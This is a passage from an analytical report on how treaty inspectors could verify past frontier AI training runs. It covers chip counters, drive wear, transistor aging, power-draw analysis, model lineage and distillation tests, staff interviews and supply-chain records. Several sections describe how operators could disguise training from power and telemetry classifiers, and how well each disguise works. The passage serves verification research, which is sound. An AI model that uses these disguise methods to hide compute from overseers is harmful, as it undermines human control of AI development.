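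Traffic between chips would distinguish the two better, since training needs far more of it. The version of the library after 610 adds a function that returns past samples of traffic on the links between NVIDIA's chips. The *Change Log* does not say how far back the samples go. An inspector would need months of them, though a few minutes' worth would help an engineer diagnose a fault.

The inspector also has to be careful with strange values. On some H100s, the lifetime count of corrected errors in one type of memory read 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. That is the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, so it looks like tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* attributes it to a miscalculation, which a driver update corrects. The InfoROM includes checksums that reveal accidental corruption, but they do not prove who wrote the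 data. The inspector would also normally read all these values through software on the operator's own machines.

The counters in today's chips are for maintenance. Baker and colleagues describe chips with security features that would log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They consider this the most transparent of the six approaches they examine, but say that the technical problems are unsolved and that insecure chips might need replacing. The chips used in the suspected run would therefore not have had such logs.

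### Wear in solid-state drives

Flash memory cells tolerate a limited number of erasures, so drives record their wear. NVMe, the interface that most data center drives use, includes a health log with the total data written, the hours powered on and an estimate of how much of the drive's rated life is used up. These totals persist when the power is off. Training runs save checkpoints repeatedly, so the log looks like a promising place to find evidence of training.

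Saving checkpoints would wear the drives very little. If the suspected run saved a 12-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 60 days, it would write 1,440 checkpoints, or about 17,300 terabytes. Spread over 1,000 drives of 15 terabytes each, that is roughly 17 terabytes per drive, slightly more than one complete fill. A drive rated for one fill a day over five years can take about 1,800 fills, so the run would use about 0.06 percent of its rated life. The drive's health log reports estimated wear in whole percentage points, which is too coarse to measure this.

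The total of data written is precise enough to include the extra 17 terabytes, but it does not distinguish them from other writes, such as when inference services store logs or save parts of long conversations for reuse. Like the driver-time total, it has no dates. Drives also fail and technicians replace them, so a rack with several new drives is normal. An inspector would learn more by comparing the health logs with the operator's account of the equipment. If the operator says a storage system came into service last month, its drives should not have a year of powered-on hours.

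### Transistor aging as a usage meter

Transistors slow down with use. Voltage and heat trap electric charge in the thin insulating layer that controls each transistor, so it takes a higher voltage to switch the transistor on. The operator cannot run a chip without causing this, and no software command can undo it. Aging resembles the change in reactor graphite more than any other trace in the building does. If inspectors could convert it into hours of work, they could measure the use of every chip without needing the operator to agree to install a meter.

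Engineers already use aging to detect recycled chips, which dealers salvage from old electronics and sell as new. *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) describes test chips with pairs of ring oscillators, which are loops of transistors that switch back and forth at a measurable rate. One oscillator in each pair aged with the chip while the other stayed mostly off. Both were on the same piece of silicon, so the difference between their speeds mainly reflected use. That difference separated used chips from unused ones. The test chips had 90-nanometer transistors, many generations older than those in current AI chips.

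Zhang and Tehranipoor also proposed a sensor that counts clock cycles or switching activity instead of relying on aging, and stores the total in write-once memory. It would be much more accurate, but the chip's designer has to include it from the start.

Estimating hours from aging is much harder than separating used chips from new ones. In a standard model of the main aging effect, the shift in a transistor's switching voltage grows with roughly the sixth root of time. Call the shift ΔV and the time under stress t. The factor A depends on the chip's design, its voltage and its temperature. Then

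ΔV = A × t^(1/6), so t = (ΔV / A)^6.

The estimated time varies with the sixth power of the measured shift, so a small error in the shift becomes a large error in the time. If the measured shift is 10 percent too high, the estimate is 77 percent too long, because 1.1^6 is about 1.77, and if it is 10 percent too low, the estimate is 47 percent too short. The estimate is also too long if the chip ran hotter or at a higher voltage than the analyst assumed. Further uncertainty arises because measured exponents vary between chips and experiments, and because transistors partly recover when the stress stops.

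Recent use is especially hard to detect. If a chip had worked for 16 months before the suspected run and then for eight more, its voltage shift would, according to the model, be only about 7 percent larger than that of an identical chip that had stopped after 16 months, since 1.5^(1/6) is about 1.07. The total change in speed over that time may be only a few percent, and new chips of the same type differ from each other by about as much. To isolate the last eight months, the inspector would need to know how each chip performed when it was new. The nvidia-smi tool cannot display transistor age.

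A treaty body would have thousands of chips to measure, so averaging would remove most of the random error, and factory test data might supply the missing starting point. This might yield a useful estimate of total hours, but it would not remove errors that affect all the chips together, such as a wrong assumption about the temperature of the building. The more serious difficulty is that inference also ages chips. The operator in this case admits the chips were busy with customers' queries, so even a perfect measurement of hours would be consistent with his account.

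Aging would be useful against that defense only if it revealed the type of work a chip had done, which it conceivably could. Training makes heavier use of the circuits that connect chips to each other, so the wear on those circuits, compared with the wear on the arithmetic units, might differ between a chip that trained models and one that served them. To test this, researchers could measure each chip in a large group of new chips of the same model, then run some on training, some on inference, and some on reinforcement learning or scientific simulation, at several temperatures and for several months. Analysts who did not know which chips had done what would then try to identify the work and estimate the hours.

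Chip aging could be evidence of past training only if training and inference aged chips differently, and the difference exceeded the ordinary variation between chips. The difference would also have to remain detectable after several months of other work, since the inspector arrives late, and hold for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation is inference. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this on data center AI chips. Until someone does, aging is best suited to the narrower task of testing claims that chips were new, in storage or switched off. For example, a method for detecting recycled chips could test an operator's claim that 5,000 chips spent last year in their boxes.

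### Cooling and power equipment

Chillers, pumps and backup generators often have controllers that count running hours, because technicians schedule maintenance by them. The totals can cover years, and maintenance companies copy them into service reports, so the inspector may find dated readings that chip counters don't provide. The reports are also useful because a technician who replaces a controller may restart its count.

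The run-hours logged by cooling and power equipment are a poor measure of computing, even when they are accurate. Data centers have spare cooling units and rotate the work among them. In cool weather, some sites use outside air and leave the chillers off. Many pumps run continuously and change speed with the load, so they log 24 hours on both quiet and busy days. Backup generators run mainly during tests and power failures. Cumulative electricity meters inside the building are a better measure, and their readings should agree with the utility's records of the site's consumption.

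A few changes in this equipment are physical. Heat slowly and irreversibly breaks down the paper insulation in a large transformer. Engineers commonly take the insulation's normal life to be around 180,000 hours at the rated temperature, and eight months is about 3 percent of that. The insulation breaks down roughly twice as fast for every six or seven degrees of extra heat, so a few hot weeks could do as much damage as months of steady load.

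None of these traces depends on the kind of computation. A chip that draws 700 watts produces 700 watts of heat, whether it is training a model or serving one. At most, the equipment could show that the site was busier than its operator admits.

### The five properties

The table applies the five properties from the nuclear cases to each trace. "Specific" here means specific to training, the distinction the inspector's case depends on.

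| Trace | Involuntary | Irreversible | Durable | Specific | Gives a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of chip memory | Yes | No | No, minutes at most | Yes, while they last | No |
| Checkpoints and logs | No | No | If the operator keeps them | Yes | Yes, total compute |
| Energy total on the chip | Yes | No | Until the driver reloads | No | Yes, energy used |
| Driver-time total | Yes | Probably, while the board remains | Yes | No | An upper limit on hours |
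| Lifetime memory errors and repairs | Yes | Largely, on recent chips | Yes | No | Very roughly |
| Data written to solid-state drives | Yes | Largely, while the drive remains | Yes | No | Yes, but not by date |
| Transistor aging | Yes | Mostly, with some recovery | Yes | Nobody has shown it | Poorly |
| Run-hours of cooling and power equipment | Yes | No | Often for years | No | Hours, but not computing |

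Only files and memory contents are specific to training, and the lasting traces that are hard to remove all measure general use. An inspector could still combine these traces, for example by comparing driver time with the chips' delivery date and the operator's account of when they were busy. If the results conflict, she has caught the operator in a false statement about the equipment, which is a reason to investigate further but does not yet show that the equipment trained a model.

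### When the logs are missing

If an inspector asks for logs from eight months ago and the operator has none, the operator may have deleted them to hide a training run. But an honest operator may also lack them, having never changed a 15-day default retention setting, promised customers to delete their data within a month, or followed the standard advice to sanitize storage before reusing it. Deletion can even harm an honest operator, because the missing customer logs would have been the best evidence that the chips were doing inference.

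Missing logs are only weak evidence of a violation. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 10 percent chance that the run took place. She puts the chance of the logs being gone at 95 percent if it did and 80 percent if it did not, since routine deletion also removes logs. The missing logs then multiply the odds of a violation by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises her estimate from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

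Now suppose a rule had required the operator to keep the logs for two years, and 95 percent of honest operators comply. An innocent site would then lack them in only 5 percent of cases. The factor becomes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises her 10 percent to about 68 percent. The empty disk and the operator's incentive to erase it are the same in both cases, but an innocent operator is now much less likely to be unable to produce the logs. If only 70 percent of honest operators complied, the factor would fall to about 3, and her 10 percent would rise only to 26 percent.

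Chandramouli and Hibbard note that American federal agencies may destroy federal records only by procedures set out in law, and they strongly advise system owners to consult records officers before sanitizing anything. Private AI developers have no equivalent general duty to preserve training logs. A treaty could create one and make failure to produce the logs a violation in itself, but only for runs that began after it took effect.

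For earlier runs, which records are missing can be more informative than the fact that some are missing. Automatic deletion removes the oldest logs first, so it does not explain why an operator would have complete logs from ten months ago and from five months ago but none from the time in between. A failed disk might explain the gap, but then there should be a repair ticket, a replacement drive with a matching date, and a technician who remembers the failure.

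## What a finished model reveals about its training

An operator that has broken a treaty can delete the logs and checkpoints of a training run without losing anything it still needs. The finished model is harder to give up because producing it was the purpose of the run, so somebody will normally keep a copy and use it. An inspector may obtain the weights, or may only be able to query the model over the internet. Either way, analysts can try to estimate how much compute the training took, learn something about the data, and test whether the model descends from another one.

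### Estimating compute from size and data

The rule of six operations per weight per token is the sum of two steps in training. According to *Estimation*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the adjustments afterwards takes about four more.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about its V4-Pro model for anyone to do the calculation. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.) That gives

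6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

just under the European threshold of 10^25. An analyst who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion weights would get about 3 × 10^26, which is 33 times too high.

Even with the right inputs, the estimate can't show which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained specialized versions of the model and then combined them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European guidelines count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. If the later stages used 7 percent as much compute as pre-training, the total would pass 10^25. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines allow developers a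 30 percent error in their own estimates, even though developers have the training logs.

Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI grades its estimates by the width of their 90 percent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. For an estimate of 9.4 × 10^24, the confident interval runs from 3 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25, and the speculative interval from 3 × 10^23 to 2.9 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

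### Estimating compute from hardware or test scores

Analysts who know the hardware can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI disclosed that one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of work by V100 chips. Epoch AI assumes 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, while 50 percent would give 1.35 × 10^22. The error is modest, but a finished model contains neither the number of chips nor the running time. The analyst has to get them from the developer or someone else, and a developer's account can be disputed, as DeepSeek's has been.

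If a developer discloses almost nothing, analysts can estimate its model's training compute from benchmark scores. They plot score against compute for models whose training compute is public, fit a curve, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. Using many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one test. The result is the compute a typical developer would have needed for those scores, so it will be too high for an unusually efficient developer and too low for a wasteful one.

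Researchers have also tried to estimate a model's size, one of the two numbers in the formula, from its answers. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. The idea is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, in its weights. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of published size and found a 90 percent prediction interval of about a factor of 3 either way. The estimates run low for models that refuse many questions.

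Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, put a lower bound on models' size by measuring how well they predict the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts. A companion test that picks the larger of two models has about 90 percent precision and recall. Nikolić assumes that the developer is not trying to distort the results, which a treaty inspector can't assume.

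Neither method measures exactly the quantities in the compute formula. Li found that factual knowledge tracks a model's total weights better than its active weights, the ones it uses on each token, and in V4-Pro the two differ by a factor of 33. The number of training tokens is also missing. If an analyst knew the number of active weights and the number of training tokens each to within a factor of 3, and the two errors were independent, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. An estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then be compatible with anything from 6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^26.

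An inspector who holds the weights can count them exactly, but working out how much data they were trained on is much harder. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) did this for small add-ons that adapt an image model to a few pictures, but nobody appears to have done it for the pre-training of a large language model.

### What the weights retain of the data

A rule might also prohibit training on certain data, such as virology papers. The obvious test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a particular document. Models usually predict text slightly better if they have trained on it. But some text is predictable anyway, so in the strongest methods the analyst trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles.

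*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested such a method on models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The method worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. (AUC is the probability that a random training document gets a higher score than a random document from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5.) Methods that save compute by skipping the reference models proved unreliable. The strong method also scales badly, since each reference model for a frontier system could take about as much compute as the run under investigation.

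Other researchers try to recover the general mix of training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share came from each domain, with an average error of about 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2 Small, two models that are tiny by current standards. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights to choose substitute data that trains a model almost as good as the original. The substitute data is useful for copying the model, but it doesn't identify which documents the developer used.

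Training dates are easier to establish. A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which it has little information about the world, and analysts can find it by asking the model about events from successive months. If a model without web access can describe events from March, some of its training took place in March or later. If the treaty came into force in January, that is enough to refute a claim that the model is older than the treaty.

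The measured boundary can be off by months. *FinCutBench* (2026) compared measured boundaries with the dates that developers publish. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the measured boundary was February 2025, the same as the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, but the training data ran until July. Two OpenAI models had boundaries two and four months later than their stated cut-offs. Asking a model for its cut-off is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on 2,226 facts and found that their claims about what they knew often didn't match what they could answer.

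A late cut-off also doesn't show that the most compute-intensive part of training happened late. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cut-offs in some models, possibly from separate stages of training. An operator could truthfully say that it pre-trained a model before the treaty and added recent news in a short update afterwards. An early cut-off is even weaker evidence of when training happened, because a developer can train on old data at any time.

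### Descent from another model

If the inspector finds a very large model on the site's storage, the operator may say that it came from the internet. This is plausible, since V4-Pro is free to download and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes it as the largest model with openly available weights at its release. If the file is identical to the public one, the inspector can confirm that in minutes by comparing the two. If the operator has fine-tuned it, the inspector needs a lineage test to check whether it was derived from the public model.

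Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning usually changes the pre-trained weights only a little. Two models with a common origin therefore resemble each other in ways that independently trained models do not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. Those tests assume that nobody has tried to disguise the relationship. For cases where somebody has, the paper proposes a different test that compares the models' internal activity.

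*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares a 100 to 300 megabyte sample of a model with a database of known models. In tests on 13 models with documented parents and 107 pairs that were not parent and child, the tool named the right parent all 13 times and reported no false matches. With only 107 such pairs, however, the actual false-match rate could still be nearly 3 percent. The tool also found no match for a model built by extending a public model from 32 layers to 48.

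The tool is cautious because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. They were thinking of disputes like one in July 2025, when an anonymous group published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

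The two errors have opposite effects in treaty inspections and copyright disputes. For a treaty inspector, a match supports the operator's innocent explanation, so a false match helps a violator, while a missed match makes an honest operator look like one. An inspectorate would need to recalibrate thresholds set for copyright disputes before using them. Even a correct match shows only where training began. The operator could have downloaded a public model and then continued training it with a prohibited amount of compute.

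Inspectors who can only query a model have weaker tests. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent and counted how often both produced the same next token. They checked whether the agreement was higher than with unrelated control models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the parent-child pairs they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the true pairs. The largest model had 4 billion weights, and the test is less likely to detect a parent when the suspect model has been heavily modified.

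A more rigorous test uses the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data, and models remember later examples slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a suspect model found each of the original model's training examples, then tested whether that likelihood rose with the example's position in the order. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test works only if the original developer kept a record of the data order and cooperates.

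### Distillation and falling compute needs

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher's text and never receives its weights. Researchers have to look at behavior instead.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, distilled small models from three known teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. Measuring the probability each student assigned to the candidates' answers gave success rates of 29, 0 and 0 percent for the three teachers, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they instead measured how much that probability had changed since an earlier checkpoint of the student, they were almost always right. An operator under suspicion may not have kept an earlier checkpoint, or may not hand it over.

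*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text a model produces. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts short grammatical sequences, and compares the suspect model's counts with those of each candidate teacher. The researchers tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and the method identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. A rival classifier identified R1 for 9 of the models on math prompts and for 1 on conversation prompts. But all 12 models shared one teacher and descended from just two distilled models. Jang and colleagues also warn that finding no match does not show that a model was never distilled.

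These tests matter because distillation can produce a capable model with little training compute. Rawat and colleagues note that a developer can query a competitor's model at scale and cheaply acquire capabilities that would otherwise need new architectures or data. An operator with a surprisingly good model could therefore claim to have distilled it using a fraction of the threshold compute. Identifying the teacher model would support that claim but not prove it, because the student could have had a very large pre-training run before distillation.

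Progress in training methods weakens the link further. Li cites an estimate that capability per weight doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. At that rate, a model trained eight months later could reach the same score with about a fifth as many weights. A compute estimate based on older models' benchmark results would then be much too high. Li finds no such trend for obscure facts, so factual recall is a better guide to size than reasoning scores. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists algorithmic progress and training distributed over several sites among the core difficulties of verification.

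### Which chips, where and when

Suppose analysts overcame these difficulties and established that a model took exactly 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 6.5 million hours to do that much computation. That could be 10,000 chips running for 27 days or 1,000 chips running for nine months, in one building or several.

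A model's weights don't record where it was trained. Their exact values depend on the hardware, because different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, but analysts would probably need the data, code and checkpoints to repeat part of the run before they could use this. Training ended no earlier than the model's data cut-off and no later than its first known use. To connect the model to a particular building, an inspector needs scheduler logs, witnesses or other evidence from outside the weights file.

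### Finding a model and not finding one

An undeclared model can be the strongest evidence that a prohibited run took place somewhere. The evidence is most convincing when the model is too large and capable to have plausibly come from a run below the threshold, matches no public model it could have been built from, and contains information about events after the treaty took effect. The operator could still argue that it bought or stole the weights, but it would then have to explain who trained them. If the treaty also banned possession of undeclared models, the operator would be in violation regardless of who trained the model.

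Failing to find a model is much less informative. V4-Pro stores most of its weights in four bits each, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, so even a model that large takes up only about a terabyte. A violator could store it in another country and would have little reason to leave a copy where inspectors were about to look.

In this example, finding an unexplained large model changes the inspector's estimate much more than finding nothing. Say she again begins with a 10 percent chance that the site carried out a prohibited run. Suppose that a search would find such a model at 30 percent of guilty sites, because operators are sometimes careless, and at 1 percent of innocent ones. Finding one multiplies the odds by 30 and raises her estimate to 77 percent. Finding nothing multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, and lowers it to 7 percent. If violators were careful enough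 to leave a copy at just 5 percent of guilty sites, an empty search would barely change her estimate.

The search can continue after the visit, however. The operator has to use the model to benefit from it, and every use creates some risk of exposure. If the operator offers it to the public, inspectors can query it from anywhere and run the tests that need only text. Baker and colleagues point out that such checks would miss models that are never released to the public, including those used to run large disinformation campaigns or cyberattacks. To find those, inspectors would have to hope for a leak or an informant.

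## Power records, suppliers, staff and intelligence

An operator can erase its own disks, but it cannot delete the evidence held by its electricity and chip suppliers, by any companies that rent it computing time, or by the people who run the project. Retention times vary by country and company, and those in the table are typical.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can establish about a past run |
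|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | The utility | Years for billing data | How much power the site drew, and when |
| Satellite and thermal images | Space agencies and image companies | Indefinitely | The size of the site, and whether its cooling was running on a given day |
| Chip sales and repairs | Manufacturers, dealers, repair firms | Five years or more | Which chips the site received, and where some of them were later |
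| Cloud contracts and bills | The cloud provider | Several years | Who rented how many chips, and for how long |
| Interviews | Current and former staff | As long as people remember | What the chips were computing, if the staff tell the truth |
| Whistleblowers | Anyone who knew of the run | As long as they remember or keep documents | The same, with names and dates to check |
| National intelligence | Governments | Indefinitely, but in secret | Potentially anything, though outsiders often can't check it |

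### Why a power record is ambiguous

Utilities usually bill large customers from meters that record average consumption over intervals of 15 to 60 minutes. If the suspected site has 10,000 H100s, it would draw around 14 megawatts at full load, including servers and cooling, and the utility's readings would show whether it had drawn that much. An operator who claims that the building stood half empty last winter could not easily explain a steady 14 megawatts. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may also need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, since a utility records only the power it supplies.

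The pattern of power use over time is a weaker clue. A single large training run keeps the chips busy day and night, so power use is steady, but it can drop suddenly if a fault stops thousands of chips at once. Customers' queries tend to rise and fall with the working day. But an operator with customers on several continents, or one that fills quiet hours with bulk jobs, would also have steady power use.

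Working out the amount of computation from the electricity is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation. Call the total energy E, the number of operations C, the average energy per operation r, and the overhead for cooling and idle equipment E₀. Then

E = r × C + E₀.

The inspector knows only E. The operator controls r, which depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the chip's voltage and where the data sits in memory.

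Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations, and legitimate software could use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each. Ignoring overhead, the inspector has to accept any total up to 14 trillion joules. An operator that does the declared work at 1.0 picojoules per operation uses 10 trillion joules, leaving 4 trillion for hidden work. If the hidden work uses 0.8 picojoules per operation, that is enough for another 5 × 10^24 operations.

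Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. They report the most hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. In the worst case the fraction is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Developers rarely train large models in 8-bit integers, so the worst case probably overstates how much training could be hidden. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work could still hide a fraction of at least 0.41.

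With the strictest extra checks, which include rerunning the declared work under observed operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059. A site with 10,000 H100s could in theory perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in eight months. If the A100 fractions also applied to H100s, 0.41 of that total would be about 8 × 10^25 operations and 0.059 would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is still above the European threshold.

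All these bounds depend on the declared work having taken place, which the inspector doubts. If the eight months of customer queries never happened, all the electricity billed could have gone to training.

### Telling training from inference by power

A sensor much faster than a billing meter can detect the repeating power pattern of a computation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and used them to build a classifier that separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models outside its training set. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, the part of each step in which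 the chip adjusts the weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits the update, and it is absent during inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three, which detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. The hardest disguise mixed inference with fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights, and the classifier detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. All the recordings came from a single chip, and the largest model had 21 billion weights.

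Chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them. Accuracy on the most difficult disguised workloads was between 43 and 87 percent, although the best classifier's detection rate fell below 90 percent for only 5 of the 20 types of disguise.

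The classifier also flagged about 3 percent of innocent runs. An inspector who scanned 10,000 chips that were all serving customers would get about 300 false alarms, so she would need to look for groups of flagged chips that worked together. A more basic weakness is that these readings pass through the operator's software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that security hardware stops the operator from altering them, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that such protections do not yet exist.

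A power meter for the whole building avoids that problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from pulses in the building's power use. In most large runs, all the chips compute at the same time, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results and draw less. This cycle takes about a second. The pulse speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the paper tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

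Only one of the eight simulated disguises, extreme variation in the work done per step, defeated the method, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In a test on a very small model, the disguise also required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, it would nearly double a run's electricity consumption, and even a billing meter that takes infrequent readings would record the increase.

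These results are less reliable than the percentages make them look, because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center. Their method detects a regular pulse in power use, so other repetitive work, including some bulk inference, can also trigger it. A large energy store between the chips and the meter could flatten the pulse, and a data center might install one just to give the local grid a steadier load.

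A run that ended eight months ago can be detected this way only if somebody was recording its power draw. The method needs readings averaged over half a second or less, so a 15-minute billing reading loses the pulse. Some high-voltage substations have recorders that take 30 or more samples a second so that engineers can reconstruct grid failures, but the North American reliability standard requires their owners to keep the data retrievable for only ten days.

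### Suppliers, satellites and cloud providers

Sales records show what equipment a site could have had. American export rules require exporters to keep their records for five years, and Chinese accounting rules require companies to keep invoices and similar vouchers for 30. Repair records can link a particular chip to a particular customer, and sometimes to a building, on a known date, because manufacturers normally log the serial number, date and sender when an owner returns a faulty chip under warranty.

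Baker and colleagues treat supplier information and financial audits as supplements to stronger checks, partly because companies can forge documents. Forgery becomes riskier when staff at both the supplier and the buyer have a way to report it. Even a genuine invoice only records the delivery, and the buyer may move the equipment later.

Satellite archives are the longest-lasting outside record. The American Landsat program has collected images since 1972 and provides them for free. Its two current satellites together pass over most places every eight days, or about 30 times in eight months, though clouds would spoil many of those images. They measure surface heat in pixels 100 meters across, which is enough to pick out the cooling equipment of a large data center and show that the site was running hot in a given month, but not why. Commercial images are sharp enough to show individual chillers,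 new substations and trucks at a loading dock, but only if a satellite happened to photograph the site on the right day.

If the operator rented its chips, the cloud provider's records are more direct evidence of the computing. A bill might show that one customer reserved 8,000 chips on a single fast network for 60 days and then released them. That pattern fits a training run better than a service for customers, which would normally keep running. However, Rahman and Tajdari note that a developer could split a run across several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Each provider would then have records of only part of the run, and the inspector would have to collect them all and recognize that the different company names belonged to the same customer.

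### Staff and informants

People are the only outside source likely to know what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues identify three separate layers of verification that rely mainly on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. All three need little new technology, so governments could start using them at short notice.

A whistleblower program is stronger when more people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Data center technicians and suppliers' employees add to these numbers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a prohibited run, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 percent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 percent. The assumption of independence is generous, because a government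 could deter all the employees at once by threatening their families.

To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly spend the same amount of time in a building the verifier controls, so the operator cannot tell who has talked. They also suggest showing employees the declarations about their own work, since someone who knows nothing of a violation may still notice that a declaration is false. Financial rewards have a precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Because rewards can attract invented accusations, Baker and colleagues propose paying only when investigators can independently confirm the allegation.

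An inspector could separately interview a network engineer, a scheduler administrator and a maintenance manager about what happened in, say, the third week of March, then compare their answers with the repair tickets. Colluding staff may struggle to keep a detailed story consistent. But Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of interviews unclear, since it depends on how well accomplices can lie, and an operator may confine the secret to a small, closely watched group. AI systems that do more of the engineering would shrink that group further.

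National intelligence agencies do not need the operator's cooperation, and Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But other governments find the evidence hard to check, because an agency may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message or an informant's report. If it publishes only its conclusion, other governments have to take that conclusion on trust.

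### The DeepSeek dispute

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes the alleged route. The chips went first to data centers in countries that permitted the sale. After companies that develop server equipment had inspected them there, smugglers dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the account came from six unnamed people, that the data centers were in Southeast Asia, and that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips. The dealers who took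 the servers apart reportedly preferred eight-chip models because they were easier to transport. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and that it follows up reports of smuggling.

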